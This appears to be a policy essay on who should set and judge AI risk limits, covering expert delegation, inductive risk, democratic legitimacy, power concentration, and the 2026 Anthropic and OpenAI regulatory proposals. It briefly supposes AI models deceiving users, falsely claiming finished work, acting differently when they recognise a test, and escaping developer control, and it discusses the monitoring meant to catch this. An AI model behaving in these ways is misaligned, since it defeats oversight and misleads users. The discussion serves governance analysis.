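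Most people who want expert control today ask only for delegation, which Dahl accepted as long as the public could take the power back. Central banks are the usual model. The British government sets an inflation target, currently 2%, and a committee at the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the bank's governor must explain why in an open letter to the finance minister.

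Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks in *Unelected Power* (2018) when this kind of delegation is legitimate. He argues that expertise alone doesn't justify it, because ministers can take expert advice and still decide themselves. The better reason, in his view, is that elected politicians struggle to keep promises that become inconvenient. He adds several other conditions, and alignment decisions meet few of them.

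| Tucker's condition | Inflation | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians would struggle to keep their commitment | They want lower interest rates before elections | They want looser safeguards when a rival is close |
| The goal is clear enough to monitor | Statisticians publish inflation every month | Nobody has an agreed measure of misalignment |
| Society has settled on the goal | Few people want high inflation | Some legislators want a ban on superintelligence, and others want hardly any rules |
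| The tools work | Interest rates affect inflation, though slowly | Developers don't fully understand why their methods succeed or fail |
| The experts make no major choices about values or about who gains and loses | Mostly true, though rates affect savers and borrowers differently | A delay could cost patients a treatment, and a release could harm people who had no say |

The first row is a strong argument for an independent AI authority, because a government in a race would be tempted to relax its own rules. The other rows suggest that the authority would be making political choices from the start. Supporters could reply that it might begin with a narrower job, such as checking whether a company's monitoring software works, and take on more as the science improves. That seems right, but someone else would still have to make the largest decisions.

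### Leaving them to elected bodies

The B / (B + L) example showed that two people who agree about the evidence can still disagree about how much risk to accept. Many supporters of democracy conclude that scientists should estimate the risk and elected representatives should decide whether to take it. Some philosophers of science think that even the estimate involves value judgements.

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when there is enough of it, and that how much is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers now call this problem inductive risk. Rudner thought people should demand stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan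 Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

Suppose a law says that monitoring software must catch at least 99% of a model's attempts to deceive its users. Evaluators stage 100 attempts, and the software catches them all. Software that misses 2% of attempts, twice what the law allows, would still get a perfect score 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). If the evaluators want less than a 5% chance of passing software that breaks the law, they need 299 trials without a miss. For less than a 1% chance, they need 459. Although the legislature set the 99% requirement, the evaluators decide how much risk of a dangerous approval to accept when they choose between 299 and 459 trials.

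Heather Douglas found such choices even earlier in the process. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), she described pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of the poison dioxin and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who calls a borderline slide harmless may miss a danger, but calling it cancerous may lead to an unnecessary regulation. An evaluator has the same problem when she reads a record of an AI agent claiming to have finished a job it only half did, and has to decide whether to count the claim as deception or as a mistake.

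Other philosophers focus on what makes authority legitimate. Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that people must be able to tell whether those with power over them are using it legitimately, so the powerful have to explain their decisions to the whole political community. Eva Erman and Markus Furendal say in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022) that AI governance needs at least a democratic minimum to be legitimate, however good its results. An AI company that approves its own models does badly by either standard. Torres complains in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026) that companies are deploying dangerous technology without the people's consent.

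Two elected representatives, Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his own proposals on 30 November, Casar replied that blog posts are nice but "Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

A legislature can't make a value judgement about every slide and every transcript. Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let others act on it. But Rudner had already pointed out that settling on a probability also means deciding that the evidence for it is good enough. The legislature could more practically say which kind of mistake is worse and by how much, and make evaluators publish their borderline decisions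 so that critics could at least check whether the result depends on them.

Timing is a more serious objection. Dean Ball, who drafted much of the White House's AI strategy in 2025, told the podcast host Wiblin that government in a democratic society is "sort of meant to be reactive". People feel the harm first and then demand a law, which comes too late if the first serious harm is irreversible. Legislatures can act before a disaster, as Cambridge's council did over gene splicing, but Congress has been slow with AI. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this to change when the Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, though they may face resistance from the president.

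### What "democratising AI" could mean

People who call for "democratising AI" often want different things. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four goals: letting more people use AI, letting more people develop it, sharing its profits more widely, and giving more people a say in how society governs it. These goals can conflict. A company that publishes a model's weights lets far more people use and modify it, but may do so even though a majority of the public would have voted against publication.

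Johannes Himmelreich objects to the fourth aim when it means having more people take part directly in more decisions. His *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) argues that existing institutions already govern much of what AI does. A bank that uses software to refuse loans, for example, must still obey anti-discrimination laws passed by elected representatives. Participation also takes time and money that could do more good elsewhere, and the public can overlook moral problems as easily as anyone else. He would rather make government agencies more democratic in how they work than ask citizens to vote on how companies design their software.

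This argument works well for loans but is weaker for frontier models. Existing institutions can't already be doing the job if no federal law requires review before release and the government keeps its voluntary review framework secret. Himmelreich could answer that this is a reason to build a proper agency, which he already recommends. His point about cost still applies to consultations of thousands of people whose answers a company may ignore.

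As a partial remedy, Dahl proposed a "minipopulus" of about a thousand randomly chosen citizens who would study one issue for perhaps a year and then announce their views. Elected representatives would still make the final decision. The group would be much larger than the nine-member Cambridge board, and nobody could pick its members for their opinions. Because AI changes quickly, a year-long process would suit lasting questions, such as how much risk to accept, better than decisions about releasing a particular model.

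### Keeping any one body from having the last word

People who want to misuse power can take control of either experts or legislatures. Dean Ball's *These Parchment Barriers* (September 2026) takes its title from James Madison's doubt that written limits alone could restrain the powerful. Rulers have always needed soldiers to obey them, officials to do the paperwork and workers to pay taxes. If machines can replace them, Ball argues, a state may stop needing its people's cooperation, and people could lose their power while they keep voting.

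Ball wants powerful actors to check one another, so that no single actor or small group can dominate the rest. But he doesn't want to spread power as widely as possible, because he thinks a world in which anyone can easily harm thousands of people is badly balanced too. He accepts that a few serious risks need collective action, but wants that action to be as narrow as possible. Ball works for OpenAI, which published his essay on its blog, though he says the views are his alone.

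Events in June had already made Ball worry about a government monopoly on frontier AI, which he argued against at length in a podcast interview that month (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*). Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 went on sale on a Tuesday and was offline by Friday. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the Commerce Department had sent the company a private letter restricting foreigners' access, apparently over worries that users could get round the model's safeguards. Ball asked people to imagine how they would react if a President Kamala Harris had restricted Elon Musk's Grok indefinitely without giving a reason. 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026) reports his claim that about 15 people were improvising the government's AI policy and bypassing its civilian experts.

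Some of his arguments are commercial. Willison (2026) quotes him saying that no one builds $100 billion data centres to serve "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access". That is true, but AI companies also have an interest in officials believing it. The argument about future governments doesn't depend on anyone's profits. In an exchange quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #176 Part 2*, a reporter asked the departing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan whether a Democratic government might use the same export powers to hold back AI. He answered, "I don't think about future governments".

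nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, tries to put numbers on the danger. The post gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, if superintelligence arrives this century and developers solve alignment. Most of that involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, largely because a government can usually see such a person coming and stop him. These are mostly gut estimates, but they are a reason not to assume that moving power from companies to a government makes it safer.

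A critic could say that dividing power among several developers makes an accident more likely. If five companies each have an independent 2% chance of losing control of a model in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%. And if any of them can release a dangerous model on its own, whether one is released will depend on the developer that is most optimistic about the risks.

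Ball's supporters can answer that checks and balances can mean that several bodies are able to stop something, without lots of people being able to launch it. If a company, a regulator and a court all had to agree before a model was released, reckless releases would be less likely, but good releases would be slower. If withdrawing a model needed the same three agreements, mistakes would also be harder to correct. A sensible design would let any one of them pause a model briefly and require more than one to agree before it goes back into use.

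### A compromise in a draft bill

Many people who think about these arguments arrive at the same compromise. Elected representatives set the limit on risk, experts judge whether a model is within it, and a third party checks the evidence. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in autumn 2026 that comes close to this. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes how it would work:

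- Congress would write the limit into law. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable risk of causing, in the near future, over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.
- Outside evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would regularly review developers and their models. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of this kind.
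- The Commerce Department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other agency could suspend it.

The bill defines the size of the harm precisely but its probability much more vaguely. A 1% chance and a 60% chance of 51 serious injuries are both foreseeable risks in one sense. Congress would be leaving the choice of threshold to a court, where it would probably be made by an unelected judge who may never have studied AI.

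Mowshowitz called the draft unacceptable, mainly because it would override important state laws in return for weak enforcement. His *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* also quotes a more sympathetic reader, Charlie Bullock, who said that even someone who takes safety seriously might weaken the emergency shutdown power if they didn't trust the executive to use it responsibly. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, later said the draft needed improvement and didn't include everything the company wanted, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

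### What OpenAI's limits leave to politics

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 is a harder test, because it would limit how capable AI becomes. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. It therefore wants to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would also have to demonstrate safeguards at each capability threshold.

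OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had set out the technical half of the proposal a week earlier. It suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means that a model is, on average, as unsure of the next token (a short piece of text) as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. If the logarithm is natural, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 for the model that solved those problems.

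Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He suggests a first limit that no developer would pass until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. The required advance might be a successor to the current monitoring method, in which software reads a model's written reasoning.

| Part of the proposal | Measurement or politics? | Who would decide? |
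|---|---|---|
| A model's perplexity | Measurement, though it depends on the test data | Each developer reports its own |
| Where the first limit lies | Mostly politics, because nobody knows which abilities lie beyond it | Developers, through a common standard |
| What monitoring must achieve before anyone passes the limit | Both | Developers again, though OpenAI does not say who would have the final word |
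| Whether a particular developer has achieved it | Measurement, with the judgement calls that Rudner and Douglas describe | OpenAI does not say |
| How far superintelligence may exceed people | Politics | "Society", by a method OpenAI does not name |

Setting the first limit would mean weighing risk against benefit, although expressing it as a number makes the decision look technical. Choosing 0.70 instead of 0.72 would mean accepting more uncertainty in exchange for whatever the better model can do. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that Pachocki doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

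OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that society will "soon" have to decide how much smarter than people AI may become, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He also linked the discussion of perplexity to the standards that companies had promised to write under the White House accord. OpenAI leaves the more immediate question, where to set the first limit, to the companies. If developers choose that limit, the milestone and the measure, a later vote in Congress would start from their choices. It would be better for Congress to approve the first limit too, even if it mostly accepted the companies' advice.

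### When people dispute the measure

Pachocki admits that perplexity has weaknesses. It doesn't correspond to any task people care about, it misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, and developers use different test data. If OpenAI published the internal code behind its figures so that outsiders could check them, developers could train on that code and get better scores without building a better model.

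Microsoft has shown that a comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its own model on the same data and reported a result of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft could do this because it had special access to the data and already used OpenAI's way of dividing text into tokens. Companies that divide text differently would need another unit of measurement.

A worse problem is that perplexity can stay almost the same while models improve. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity, though they were released almost three years apart. OpenAI made most of its progress in that time by training models to reason, and a limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have missed nearly all of that progress. The researcher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph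 results from how it took the measurements, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

The choice of measure determines which companies have to stop first. If the limit were based on prediction, a company that relies on better prediction would reach it early, while a rival that relies on reasoning could go on improving. Experts can explain these effects, but choosing a measure means deciding who bears the burden. A law could name several measures and apply the safeguards as soon as a model crosses any of them. It would also need a way to replace a measure that stops working, because Congress could take longer to pass an amendment than a company takes to build the next model.

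### When experts differ by a factor of ten

Suppose Congress sets the limit at a 2% chance of serious loss of control and appoints two experts to judge a model. One estimates the chance at 0.5% and the other at 5%. Their ordinary average is 2.75%, so the model fails. With the geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer, the combined estimate is √(0.5 × 5), or about 1.6%, so the model passes. If any estimate above 2% were enough to block a model, this one would fail whatever the first expert said.

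The result depends on how the law combines the two experts' answers, since neither expert has made a mistake and the model has not changed. A legislature could easily forget to specify this rule. If the panel had a third expert and followed the middle estimate, the government could usually get the result it wanted by appointing an optimist or a pessimist to the last seat.

Congress could reduce this problem by choosing the rule for combining the experts' judgements, and the method of appointing the experts, before it knows which models these choices will affect. It could also require the experts to explain why they disagree. If they disagree about one assumption, such as whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, it may be worth taking a few weeks to test that assumption. If they disagree about minds that nobody has built yet, more tests may not help, and elected representatives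 will have to decide under uncertainty and should not present the decision as the experts' own.

### When evidence is secret or time is short

The restriction on Claude Fable 5 allowed for none of this. The same officials decided how much risk was acceptable and whether the model exceeded that level, and they did so within days and in a private letter. They may have been right, but the decision failed Lazar's standard because the public could not tell whether they had used their power properly. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic facts about the federal review that outsiders still did not know in October, including which models it covers.

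Information is sometimes kept secret for reasons unrelated to safety. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic may be unable to publish perplexity figures before 14 December because American securities law restricts what a company can say just after its shares go on sale. A legislature could exempt safety evidence from such rules. For details too dangerous to publish, it could give a few of its members full access, as Congress did with atomic energy, although those members became enthusiasts for the programme they oversaw. An independent evaluator with the right to tell the public if officials misdescribe the evidence would be a useful second check.

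Short deadlines are harder to deal with, because somebody has to act before the legislature can meet. In Britain, the government can give the Bank of England orders about interest rates in extreme economic circumstances, but the orders lapse after 28 days unless Parliament approves them. An emergency order against an AI model could work the same way, letting officials act in an afternoon but requiring them to give their reasons within a month. Anthropic's draft bill protects companies better by making the government go to court first, but the model might stay in use while lawyers prepare the case.

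Rules may also be able to set aside time for these decisions in advance. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes "speed limits" on using AI to improve AI. According to InfoCom, the plan would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build better ones. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and the government could block training or deployment if its safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. Anthropic plans to try its own wait of only 14 days. That might be enough time for evaluators to repeat a suspicious test, but hardly enough for a congressional committee to hear from them and dispute their findings.
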